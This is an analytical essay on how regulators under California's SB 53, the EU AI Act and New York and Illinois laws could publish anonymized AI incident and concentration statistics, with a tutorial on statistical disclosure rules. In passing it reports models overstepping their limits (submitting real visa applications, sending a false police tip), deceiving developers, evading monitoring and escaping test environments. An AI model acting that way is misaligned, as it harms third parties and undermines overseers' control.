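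SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated". It doesn't set a minimum number of incidents or companies behind a published figure, though many statistical offices do, and it doesn't prescribe a method for checking whether readers could undo the anonymity. A list with a paragraph on each incident, with names removed, might pass as anonymized but would be hard to call aggregated. A table of counts fits the wording better.

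The limits on the report's content are stricter than the rule for sending filings to other officials. Cal OES "shall not include" information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or information that any federal or state law prohibits. These limits have no balancing test and no public-interest exception.

A developer could reasonably argue that this ban extends to figures from which a rival could work out a secret. The secret loses its value either way, so the ban would serve little purpose if it covered only the secret itself. On this reading, Cal OES has to practise statistical disclosure control, even though the term does not appear in SB 53.

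SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish the annual report, but the public-records exemption doesn't cover it, so anyone could presumably request a copy. The ban on trade secrets in the report also makes most sense if the public will read it, since the Legislature and the Governor can already receive full incident reports.

Subdivision (g) doesn't cover the summaries of internal-use risk. The largest developers file these summaries at regular intervals, which makes them the more promising of the two kinds of filing for tracking the industry over time. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish anything based on them, but it doesn't expressly forbid it either. Much like the AI Office under Article 78, Cal OES has a decent argument for publishing a harmless total but no clear permission. Its position is slightly weaker in one respect, because a developer could argue that the Legislature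 asked for aggregates from one kind of filing and deliberately left out the other.

The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on employees' warnings, also beginning on 1 January 2027, and must protect the employees' confidentiality as well. Employees could be harder to protect than a company, because the law covers only those responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and a developer may have few of them.

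No annual report had come due by early December 2026. Cal OES's page on the law links to the portal and the statute but does not mention regulations, a report or a method for anonymizing incidents.

### Why removing the name is not enough

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two incidents that show the difficulty. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September.

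Neither incident clearly meets SB 53's current definition, but suppose both did. If the annual report contained the line "In July, a model sent false information to a police force", anyone who had followed the news could identify Anthropic. Leaving out the month wouldn't help much, because few incidents of this kind involve the police.

A reader can look systematically for the company behind an entry in the official report. They list every incident that the press or a company has described, with its date, the kind of failure and who was affected, then cross out those that don't match the entry. If only one remains, they have probably identified the company. Developers add to the list by disclosing incidents themselves. OpenAI named both itself and Hugging Face in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and it disclosed six more incidents in September, according to *OpenAI unveils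 new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

Recognising a company isn't harmful if the reader learns nothing else. Cal OES reveals no secret by repeating a fact that Anthropic has already published. The harm comes from anything the entry adds. Suppose the line about the police continued, "The developer took ten weeks to notice because its monitoring did not record web forms." Readers would learn of a specific weakness in a named company's defences. Hoefer points out that a candid report may also reveal what engineers knew at the time, which would interest a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

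Replacing the entries with counts removes most of this detail, but small counts can still reveal something. The table below is invented.

| Kind of incident | Internal use | Public use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceived its developer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control with injury | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose newspapers have reported that developer A's public product injured someone after A lost control of it. Readers will assume that the single incident in the second row is A's. They can then infer that Cal OES classified the incident as a loss of control, a classification A may be disputing in court.

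Developer B filed one of the two deception reports, so it knows there was exactly one other. If B knows that only four other companies use such models internally, it can narrow the source to those four. If a former employee of developer C has told a reporter about a model that evaded monitoring, B can be fairly sure that the other report was C's.

The zeros also reveal information. If the press has described a case in which a public chatbot deceived its developer, the zero in the first row suggests that the company didn't report the case or that Cal OES didn't think it qualified. Removing names can't prevent this inference because the cell contains no names.

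Cal OES could avoid nearly all of these problems by publishing only the total of three, but legislators would learn very little from it and could not tell whether the incidents had anything in common. Cal OES could also combine several years to get larger counts, but legislators would then learn about a new kind of failure a few years late.

### Redactions in developers' own documents

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

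The developer alone decides what to redact. SB 53 doesn't require it to show Cal OES what it removed, and Cal OES has no express power to reject a claim of secrecy as the European Commission can. The Attorney General could presumably sue a large developer over an unnecessary redaction, since the penalties cover failure to publish a compliant document, but would first have to suspect that the hidden text was safe to publish.

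This right to redact applies only to documents that a developer publishes. SB 53 gives no similar right for filings to Cal OES, but a company that writes its own summary hardly needs one, because it can leave out sensitive details.

### Reporting to the federal government instead

Cal OES may eventually receive fewer incident reports, because Section 22757.13 allows it to adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident rules. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but they don't have to require any report to California.

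A developer that wants to use this route declares its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standards, and breaking those standards violates California law. If the federal standards stop meeting the conditions, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

A possible candidate appeared in October 2026. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The White House's AI task force is also designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials.

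Being voluntary doesn't disqualify the practices, because SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate guidance that merely "states" standards. The practices are broader than California's definition in that they don't require injury or catastrophic risk. But they focus on agents that cross a boundary on their own, while California's definition also covers the theft of a model's weights that results in a death. Cal OES might reasonably decide that the practices are not equivalent. A federal statute could settle the matter more clearly, and Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime.

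The federal route would make California's statistics incomplete. Suppose five developers have two incidents each, and three of them report only to the federal government. Cal OES would receive four reports instead of ten, and its annual report, which covers only incidents it has reviewed, would make the industry look safer than it was. The smaller number would also make the other two developers easier to identify. Cal OES would still receive the risk summaries, because they are required by a different section that the federal route doesn't replace.

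### Proposals to change SB 53

California may soon widen the definition of an incident. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend changes. The agency was to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. It was also to consider having independent organisations verify the risk assessments and other safety documents that companies must file.

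The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and let the state set baseline safety standards and order the emergency shutdown of a model. They also call for transparency about AI systems that do AI research, and for a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. The Governor's summary doesn't specify whether the public or only the state would receive the information about AI systems that do research, which makes a large difference to what anyone outside Cal OES could learn.

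The Legislature would still have to act on these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). OpenAI, a large developer, said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

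In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they list how incident information is triaged among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES. If the law is meant to produce evidence, there is a good case for letting people beyond the statute's short list of officials learn from it.

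GovAI goes further on sharing, recommending that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that regulators make sure the lessons reach the whole industry. It also proposes testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, which GovAI takes as a sign that the existing reporting rules have gaps.

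More reports would make it easier to anonymize an individual incident, because a single escape from a test environment is recognisable but one of 40 might not be. The companies would be just as easy to identify, because the number of developers would stay the same and each could still subtract its own reports from the total.

Independent verification would make the filings, and any statistics based on them, more reliable. But an organisation that verified several developers' filings would pose the same risk as a financial adviser who works for several competitors.

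### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's confidentiality terms resemble California's, but the office has a weaker duty to protect companies when it passes on reports. It "may consider, at its discretion" the risks to trade secrets, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, whereas Cal OES must strongly consider them. Incident reports and internal-use risk assessments are exempt from New York's public-records law. The office's annual report starts on 1 January 2028, a year later than California's, and combines anonymized and aggregated incident data with any other information the office considers relevant to the safety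 of frontier models. When it writes its rules, the office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This gives New York a clearer route than California to publishing statistics on more than incidents, provided that they serve the law's aims of safety and transparency.

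Illinois relies more on documents that companies publish. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, and large developers also send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, notes that the law exempts certain information from the state's Freedom of Information Act. But Illinois also requires independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The company chooses what to redact, and anonymity isn't an issue because each report covers one named company.

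## What the filings could show about concentration

Even a regulator with clear permission to publish statistics would need a comparable number from every large company to measure concentration. Most of what the AI Office and Cal OES receive, or could easily request, is either text about safety or figures about a single model.

### What to measure

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough guide to who can build the most capable models. It is less useful as a guide to who can run them for millions of people, which depends on computing capacity. Whoever owns the chips also has some power over the developers who rent them.

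User numbers show how many people a company could influence by changing how its model answers. Revenue shows which companies earn enough to pay for the next generation of models, although investors may pay for it instead. Deployment in important institutions, such as ministries, hospitals and banks, may be the most direct measure of power of the three, because a company with few customers could have a lot of leverage if one of them were an army.

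These measures can easily rank companies differently. One company might have 60% of the users and another the largest training run, while a cloud company owns half the chips and has no model of its own. A regulator would have to decide which measures it cared about before collecting any data.

### The Model Documentation Form

The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, whether or not the provider signed the Code of Practice. The documentation must include the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, the computation, time and energy used in training, and how the provider distributes the model. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has a box for each item and specifies how precise the answers must be.

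| Field | What the AI Office gets | What national authorities get | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Parameters, to two significant figures | One of eight ranges | Who builds the largest models |
| Training compute | Operations, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Who puts the most computation into a model |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Average number of chips in a training run |
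| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Cross-check on compute |
| Size of training data | Data points, to two significant figures | One significant figure | Limited, because units differ |
| Computation for a sample task | Operations, to two significant figures | The same | Efficiency of a model in use |
| Distribution channels | A list | The same list | Dependence on particular platforms |
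| Users, revenue, total chips | No field | No field | None |

The table sets a minimum precision, so providers may give more digits. The AI Office holds these figures only if it has asked for them, and it doesn't seem to have done so in August. National authorities have to go through the Office to get them.

Training compute is the most useful field for measuring concentration. Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, which hardly matters here. Differences in method are a bigger problem, because providers may estimate their compute, and each describes its own method until the Commission adopts a common one.

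The training-time field also indicates roughly how many chips were used to train a model. A chip-day is one chip working for one day, so dividing chip-days by the number of days in training gives the average number of chips working at once. The form's own example has 90 days of training, with 400,000 chip-days on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 on the newer H100s, which works out to about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. But each answer has only one significant figure, so the number of A100s could be anywhere from about 3,700 to 5,300. The calculation also leaves out chips the company was using for something else, such as serving customers or training another model.

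Energy figures add little new information when providers base them on their computing resources, as Annex XI allows. The form also lets a provider write "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier hasn't given it the details it needs for an estimate. Developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are more likely to be in this position.

Data sizes are hard to add up because providers may use different units, such as tokens (short pieces of text), documents or hours of video. The form's box for computation during use covers a sample task that the provider chooses, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A regulator could multiply this figure by the number of such tasks to estimate how much computation goes into serving customers, but the form has no box for that number.

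Other fields are descriptive. The list of distribution channels might show that a model is available through an app and through another company's software, but not how many people use either. Providers also describe the kinds of AI system that could include their model, but a provider can write that its model is suitable for hospitals even if no hospital has bought it.

The field for "model dependencies" is more promising. A provider that made its model by modifying another names the original there. If 20 of 50 models derive from one company's model, a flaw in that model could affect all 20, even if 20 different companies sell them. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has the same field, so anyone could try to count the models derived from each original without seeing a confidential filing. The count would have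 gaps, because many developers have published only cursory summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv.

### User numbers

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones and should count as having systemic risk. They include the number of registered end-users, as well as parameters, data and training compute. The Commission must also presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

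Providers don't routinely file user numbers. The Commission would normally ask for them when considering a particular model, and Annex XIII gives it the least reason to ask about the largest developers. The Act already presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, so the Commission doesn't need user numbers to classify it. If the AI Office collected user numbers only to classify models, it might get them from a mid-sized company with a popular app and not from OpenAI. Asking for them when assessing a model's risks would probably cover the large providers better.

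The number of registered users is also an imperfect measure. One person may have accounts with three developers and be counted three times, while someone who uses a model through another company's software may be missing from its developer's total. The 10,000 threshold is even less informative, because it shows only whether a developer meets it, and every large developer probably does.

### Figures reported in ranges

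The versions that national authorities receive are a ready-made example of coarsened data, meaning figures that someone has deliberately made less precise. For model size, the eight ranges are:

- 1 to 500 million parameters
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- more than 1 trillion

Companies that build products on a model also get its size range, which the provider must offer without waiting for a request. The range is therefore much less secret than the model's exact size.

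Ranges this wide make shares very uncertain. Suppose developer A ticks 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters, while B and C both tick 100 to 500 billion. A's share of the three models' total could be anywhere from 33% (500 billion out of 1,500 billion) to 83% (1,000 billion out of 1,200 billion). The top range has no upper limit, so if A had ticked that one, its share could be close to 100%.

Filings that give compute only as an order of magnitude show even less about concentration. Suppose three developers each report training compute of 10^25 operations, and that answer covers anything from 10^25 to 10^26. Any one of them could have between 5% and 83% of the total, so a national authority could not tell whether the industry was evenly divided or dominated by one company.

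The public training-data summary has even wider ranges, with three for each type of data.

| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

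The upper limit of the middle range for text data is 10,000 times the lower limit, while the form's parameter ranges between 5 billion and 1 trillion each span a factor of two to five. The form gives 15 trillion tokens as an example of a training set's size. That is already in the highest range for text, so the largest developers may all tick the same box. Providers may also leave out datasets that keep changing, or give the size of their text data in another unit.

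The European Commission deliberately kept the public summaries of training data vague. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes a "careful balancing exercise" between transparency and trade secrets. Providers give one range for each type of data, added up across all sources, without disclosing the exact mix of sources. The summary is a useful precedent because it shows that the Commission will make a named company publish a figure about its training if the range is wide enough. But the summary was meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and ranges that suit them may be too wide for comparing the largest developers. Measuring concentration would require narrower ranges at the top of the scale.

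### California's reports as data

Cal OES could not calculate market or compute shares from the four items required in an incident report (date, reasons, description and internal use). A developer could mention its computing capacity in a summary of internal-use risk, but it doesn't have to.

Cal OES can count incident reports, but a developer's share of those reports is a poor measure of its share of the industry. A developer that files six of ten reports might have the most dangerous models, or it might just monitor them better and notice more failures.

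Only companies above SB 53's thresholds for compute and revenue have to send summaries, so Cal OES can estimate how many developers are above both by counting the companies that send them. It can't tell from the summaries whether those developers are just above the thresholds or a hundred times larger, and SB 53 gives it no express power to ask.

### How many companies file

In the EU, the best evidence comes from lists of companies that have signed the Code or received questions. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 companies, plus xAI (now SpaceXAI), which signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the page, new signatures may take time to appear, but that delay doesn't explain why the list is shorter than Kroet's count.

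These are counts of signatories, and nobody outside the Office knows how many signatories have submitted documentation. Most of the more than 30 companies that received copyright questions had disclosed too little, so the total number of providers is probably well above 30. Most providers matter little for measuring concentration, because only a few train the largest models.

The Office should have a better count of those few. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Office doesn't have to request these notifications, so it could already publish the number of companies and models above the threshold. The Commission's page about the Code refers only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

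There is no official count for California either. McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as examples of companies the law covers, so probably at least four companies send risk summaries. SpaceXAI could well be a fifth, and Amazon and Microsoft would qualify if they have trained large enough models. The total is probably below ten. The number that have reported an incident could be much smaller, even zero, because few events qualify.

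### Missing companies

A concentration measure that leaves out a small company is still roughly right, but one that leaves out a large company can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of six developers, the HHI was 2,602. Without F, the smallest, it would be 2,806. Without B, the second largest, it would be 3,515, and the industry would look much more concentrated than it is.

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories, but they still have to comply with the Act if they put models on the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission's powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. The Office could therefore ask them for the information in Annex XI. But the annex doesn't specify how many significant figures to report, so their answers might be harder to compare with those of signatories. The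 same goes for SpaceXAI, which didn't sign the chapter that contains the form.

Other gaps come from the scope of the two laws. The Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which is a thousandth of California's threshold of 10^26. A combined EU and Californian total would mix a fairly broad group of companies with a very small one. The California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous enough to need another law.

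In the EU, providers of free and open-source models generally don't have to write the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that a company keeps out of the EU may also be missing from the filings. Because the Commission won't reveal which versions are available in the EU, outsiders could struggle to tell which models a published total covered.

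### Figures that don't add up

Even with every company included, the form gives figures for models, but a concentration measure needs figures for companies. Suppose developer A has one model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and developer B has three separate models trained with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 × 10^25. If the Office compares each company's largest model, A has 71% of the compute. If it adds up all the models, A and B have 50% each. The first method is better for judging which company has the most capable model, and the second for judging which has done the most training.

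Adding up the compute of different models can also count the same training twice. If B made its second model by training the first one further, the second model's cumulative compute may include everything that went into the first. If another company does the extra training, it normally becomes a provider under the Commission's guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that added 0.8 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would be below this threshold, so its work might not appear in any filing. A company above the threshold documents only its own modification.

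Corporate groups are another complication, because the form has a box for the provider's legal name but none for its parent company. Suppose three providers have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. The HHI is 3,750, but if the two smaller providers belong to the same group, it should be 5,000. The Office could fairly easily find out which group a large company belongs to, but it would need a consistent rule for joint ventures and partial ownership.

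The date of the figures also matters, because developers release models at different times. Suppose developers A and B train equally large models, but A releases its model in March and B in September. Figures for June would compare A's new model with B's old one, and A would seem to have pulled ahead.

### Which statistics are possible

The table sorts figures into those a regulator can compute now, those that exist in providers' documentation, and those that would need new questions. Some measures are beyond both regulators. For example, Oracle is one of the largest owners of AI chips, but the Office sends its questions to companies that provide models, so it couldn't produce complete figures for chip ownership. Developers may not know which institutions use their models, especially if customers reach a model through a cloud company or download it and run it themselves, so someone would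 have to ask the institutions.

Revenue is also difficult to use, because both laws look at a company's whole revenue. Google would look dominant largely on the strength of its advertising business. A useful measure would need separate figures for AI revenue, but the Office would have trouble justifying them as strictly necessary for its work.

| Measure | AI Office | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers above a compute threshold | Now, from notifications | Now, from the companies that send summaries |
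| Number of models based on another company's model | Now, from public summaries, with gaps | No |
| Shares of training compute or model size | After requesting existing documentation | No |
| Average chips in each developer's largest training run | After requesting existing documentation, but imprecise | No |
| Shares of registered users | Needs a new question | No |
| Shares of all the chips that developers use | Needs a new question that is harder to justify | No |
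| Shares of AI revenue | Needs a new question that is harder to justify | No |
| Shares of the world's AI chips, by owner | No | No |
| Shares of deployment in important institutions | No | No |

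## Rules for deciding when a total reveals one firm's figure

Suppose the AI Office has asked every large developer for its training compute and wants to publish the total. It first has to decide whether a reader could work out one developer's figure from the total. A statistical office may have to decide this for thousands of figures in one set of tables, so it applies fixed rules.

In the rules below, X is the total and x1, x2, x3 and so on are the companies' figures, largest first. Statisticians call each figure in a table a cell, and they suppress (withhold) a cell that fails the rule they are applying. The rules assume that no company's figure is negative, which is true of chips, users and compute.

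### The minimum count

The simplest rule requires a total to cover a minimum number of companies, usually three. Exact figures are easy to recover from a total that covers only one or two. With three or more, a company that knows only its own figure can't work out any other company's exactly.

Offices differ on whether the number of companies is itself confidential. Sullivan's *An Overview of Disclosure Principles* (1992) explains that the US Census Bureau never treated it as confidential. British law prohibits publishing the number of survey returns if it is below five, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). A similar law in California would prevent Cal OES from revealing that four developers had sent it risk summaries.

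A minimum count does nothing about close estimates. The region with one huge mining company and 50 tiny ones would pass easily.

### The dominance rule

Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the n largest companies account for more than k% of it. Statisticians write this as (n,k), so a (1,75) rule means withholding a total if one company accounts for more than 75% of it. The British guidance gives (1,60), (1,75) and (2,90) as examples.

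Setting n to 1 is risky because it ignores what the second-largest company knows. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, the total is 100,000 and the two largest companies have 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes a (1,90) rule, since the largest company has only half of it. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 51,000, which is 2% above the true figure. The two largest AI companies could easily be similar in size, as Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest.

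### Deriving the p% rule

The p% rule is based on this kind of subtraction. The second-largest company knows the total, X, and its own figure, x2, so it can calculate X − x2. The result is the largest company's figure, x1, plus the smaller companies' figures. Since none of those figures can be negative, x1 can't be more than X − x2.

If the second company uses this ceiling as its estimate of x1, the estimate is too high by the smaller companies' combined figure, X − x1 − x2. The office chooses a percentage p and requires the error to be at least p% of the true value. A total is therefore unsafe if

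X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The office doesn't need to check the other pairs of companies. When company i estimates company j's figure in this way, the error as a fraction of the true value is (X − xi − xj) / xj. The numerator is smallest when i and j are the two largest companies, and the denominator is largest when j is the largest, so the error is smallest when the second-largest company estimates the largest. If that estimate isn't within p% of the true value, no company can estimate a rival's figure to within p%. Someone outside the group has no figure to subtract, so their estimate is even less accurate.

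Sullivan works through a case in which the largest company has $17,000 in sales, the second has $1,000 and the rest have $177 between them. With p at 15, the rest would need at least $2,550 in sales for the office to publish the total. The office withholds it because the second company could subtract its own sales from the total and learn that the largest company's sales are at most $17,177, about 1% above the true figure.

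A higher p protects firms more but requires offices to withhold more totals. British offices typically choose a p between 5 and 25. Statistics Netherlands chose a p between 5 and 15, according to Hundepool and de Wolf's *Statistical disclosure control* (2011).

The table applies the p% rule, with p at 10, and a (2,75) dominance rule to two invented groups of companies.

| | Three companies | Five companies |
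|---|---|---|
| Figures | 60, 35, 5 | 50, 30, 12, 5, 3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Second company's estimate of the largest | 65 | 70 |
| Smaller companies' combined figure | 5 | 20 |
| Minimum under the p% rule | 6 | 5 |
| Result of the p% rule | Unsafe | Safe |
| Share of the two largest | 95% | 80% |
| Result of the dominance rule | Unsafe | Unsafe |

### Why the rules disagree about the five companies

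The five-company total easily passes the p% rule but fails the dominance rule. Merola's *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* makes this difference easier to understand by rewriting both rules as limits on the accuracy of an estimate.

In Merola's account, the dominance rule concerns an outsider who knows only the total, X, and wants the combined figure for the n largest companies. That figure can't exceed X, so the outsider uses X as the estimate. Requiring this estimate to be wrong by at least a fraction p of the true figure is the same as capping the companies' share of the total at k = 1/(1 + p), which means p = (1 − k)/k. A rule that allows the top two companies 75% of the total therefore requires an error of at least 0.25/0.75, or about 33%.

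For the five companies, the outsider estimates the top two's combined figure at 100 when it is really 80. The error is 25%, so the total fails the dominance rule. It passes the p% rule, which uses the second company's estimate of the largest company's figure. That estimate is 70 when the true figure is 50, an error of 40%. Both estimates are 20 too high, but the dominance rule divides this by 80 and the p% rule divides it by 50. The rules would still disagree if the office raised p to 33, because an error of 40% would still be enough to pass.

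*Magnitude tabular data* treats the dominance rule's extra strictness as overprotection and recommends the p% rule. Merola sees the strictness as an advantage, because a total that passes a dominance rule for the top two also passes the p% rule with the corresponding p. For AI developers the p% rule seems better, because the two largest developers' combined figure is close to what a public measure of concentration is supposed to show.

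Neither rule covers a reader who makes a better guess than the ceiling. If the second-largest of the five companies knows its rank, it knows that the largest has between 30 and 70. The midpoint, 50, is the correct figure, though the company can't know that. Merola proposes stricter tests for readers who guess the midpoint. With p at 10, one of these tests requires the largest company to have less than about 45% of the total, and the five companies would fail it.

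### Allowing for what readers already know

The prior–posterior rule, or (p,q) rule, extends the p% rule to a second company that can already estimate the smaller companies' combined figure to within q%. A total is unsafe if

X − x1 − x2 < (p/q) × x1

The p% rule is the special case in which q is 100, so the second company knows only that the smaller companies' figures are between zero and twice their true values.

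Suppose the second of the five companies can estimate the smaller three's combined figure to within 20%. The actual figure is 20, so the estimate falls between 16 and 24. Subtracting those two numbers from 70 gives a range of 46 to 54 for the largest company, which is within 8% of its true figure. With p at 10 and q at 20, the smaller companies' combined figure would have to be at least half of x1, or 25, for the total to be safe. It is only 20, so a total that was safe under the p% rule is now unsafe.

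Epoch AI's range for SpaceXAI's compute, for example, runs only about 12% above and below its midpoint. If readers knew the smaller developers' combined compute that well, with p at 10 those developers would together need at least 83% as much compute as the leader for the total to pass. Other developers' ranges are much wider, and Merola warns that it is hard to say how much a typical intruder knows. A regulator could at least start from published estimates when it chooses q.

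### Recovering a withheld figure from a table

Withholding an unsafe figure isn't enough if readers can calculate it from the figures around it. The table below, adapted from Sullivan, gives the value of three industries in a state with two metropolitan areas. The office has withheld one unsafe figure.

| | Whole state | Area 1 | Area 2 | Rest of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 173,536 | 14,566 | 45,105 | 113,865 |
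| Industry 1 | 84,842 | 5,413 | withheld | 61,252 |
| Industry 2 | 43,588 | 1,377 | 20,146 | 22,065 |
| Industry 3 | 45,106 | 7,776 | 6,782 | 30,548 |

Anyone can subtract 5,413 and 61,252 from 84,842 to get the missing figure, 18,177. The office therefore has to withhold some safe figures too. Statisticians call the unsafe figure a primary suppression and the extra ones secondary suppressions.

If the office withholds one more figure in the same row, a reader can no longer find the first by subtracting along the row, but can still subtract down the column. In this table, the office can prevent both by withholding the figures for industries 1 and 3 in both areas. The three additional figures, called secondary suppressions, total 19,971. Sullivan also gives an alternative that would protect the figure but withhold 103,463, so the office would normally choose the first set, which withholds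 less.

Readers can still calculate a range for the missing figure. The two withheld figures for industry 1 must add up to 23,590, and the two for area 1 must add up to 13,189. The missing figure is therefore between 10,401 and 23,590. The office has to check that this range is wide enough. If the figure covers the companies in Sullivan's earlier example, the second-largest company can subtract its 1,000 from the top of the range and conclude that the largest has at most 22,590. That limit is 33% above the true figure of 17,000, well beyond the required 15%.

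Even in a table that looks safe, readers can sometimes combine published totals to work out a withheld figure. Sullivan gives an example with withheld figures a, b, c, d and k. In the published totals, a + c = 70, b + d = 100 and a + b = 90. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives c + d = 80. In another row, c + d + k = 120, so k is 40. Offices use software to find such combinations.

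If a row has two withheld cells with one company in each, either company can also work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the cells' combined value. A table of developers by home country could easily have several cells with only one company.

Secondary suppression removes little from a big table. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a test on a table of 16,530 cells, in which the better of two programs made secondary suppressions in about 11% of the cells, which held about 2% of the total value. But in a table with two rows and two columns, plus totals, protecting a single cell requires withholding all four. A regulator with six developers would probably do better to merge categories or publish only the overall total. An advantage of merging is that combining two safe cells always gives another safe cell under both the p% and dominance rules.

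### Subtraction across years and releases

Two totals that are each safe to publish can still reveal one firm's figure when one is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example, six developers had 1,000,000 chips between them. If a seventh, G, starts filing the next year with 90,000 and the other six report the same figures as before, the total rises to 1,090,000 and anyone can subtract to find G's exact figure. Both totals pass the p% rule at p = 10, but their difference covers only one company. When a company stops filing, the fall in the total likewise reveals the last figure it reported.

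Growth among the other companies provides some protection. Suppose the six grow by 3%, bringing the new total to 1,120,000, and readers know that their growth was between 2% and 4%. Readers can then place G's figure between 80,000 and 100,000, still a close estimate. But if the six grow by 75%, and readers know only that the increase was between 50% and 100%, G's figure could be anything from zero to 340,000. Subtraction therefore gives a less precise estimate in a fast-growing industry, although each existing developer can narrow the range using its own growth.

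A revised total for the same date is riskier, because growth in the other firms' figures can't obscure a newcomer's. If a regulator publishes a total for five developers and then adds a sixth that filed late, anyone can subtract the first total from the second to get the sixth developer's figure. *Technical Notes*, an appendix to a US federal guide on disclosure, recommends withholding the same figures in the final tables as in the preliminary ones, then checking the final tables for new disclosures. A regulator could also wait until every developer has filed, or apply the p% rule to the difference between the two totals before publishing the second.

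Publishing the change between two years can also reveal a withheld figure. If an office withholds the figure for 2027 but publishes the figure for 2028 and the change between the two years, readers can subtract to get the 2027 figure. *Technical Notes* therefore says to withhold the change if the office withheld either year's figure.

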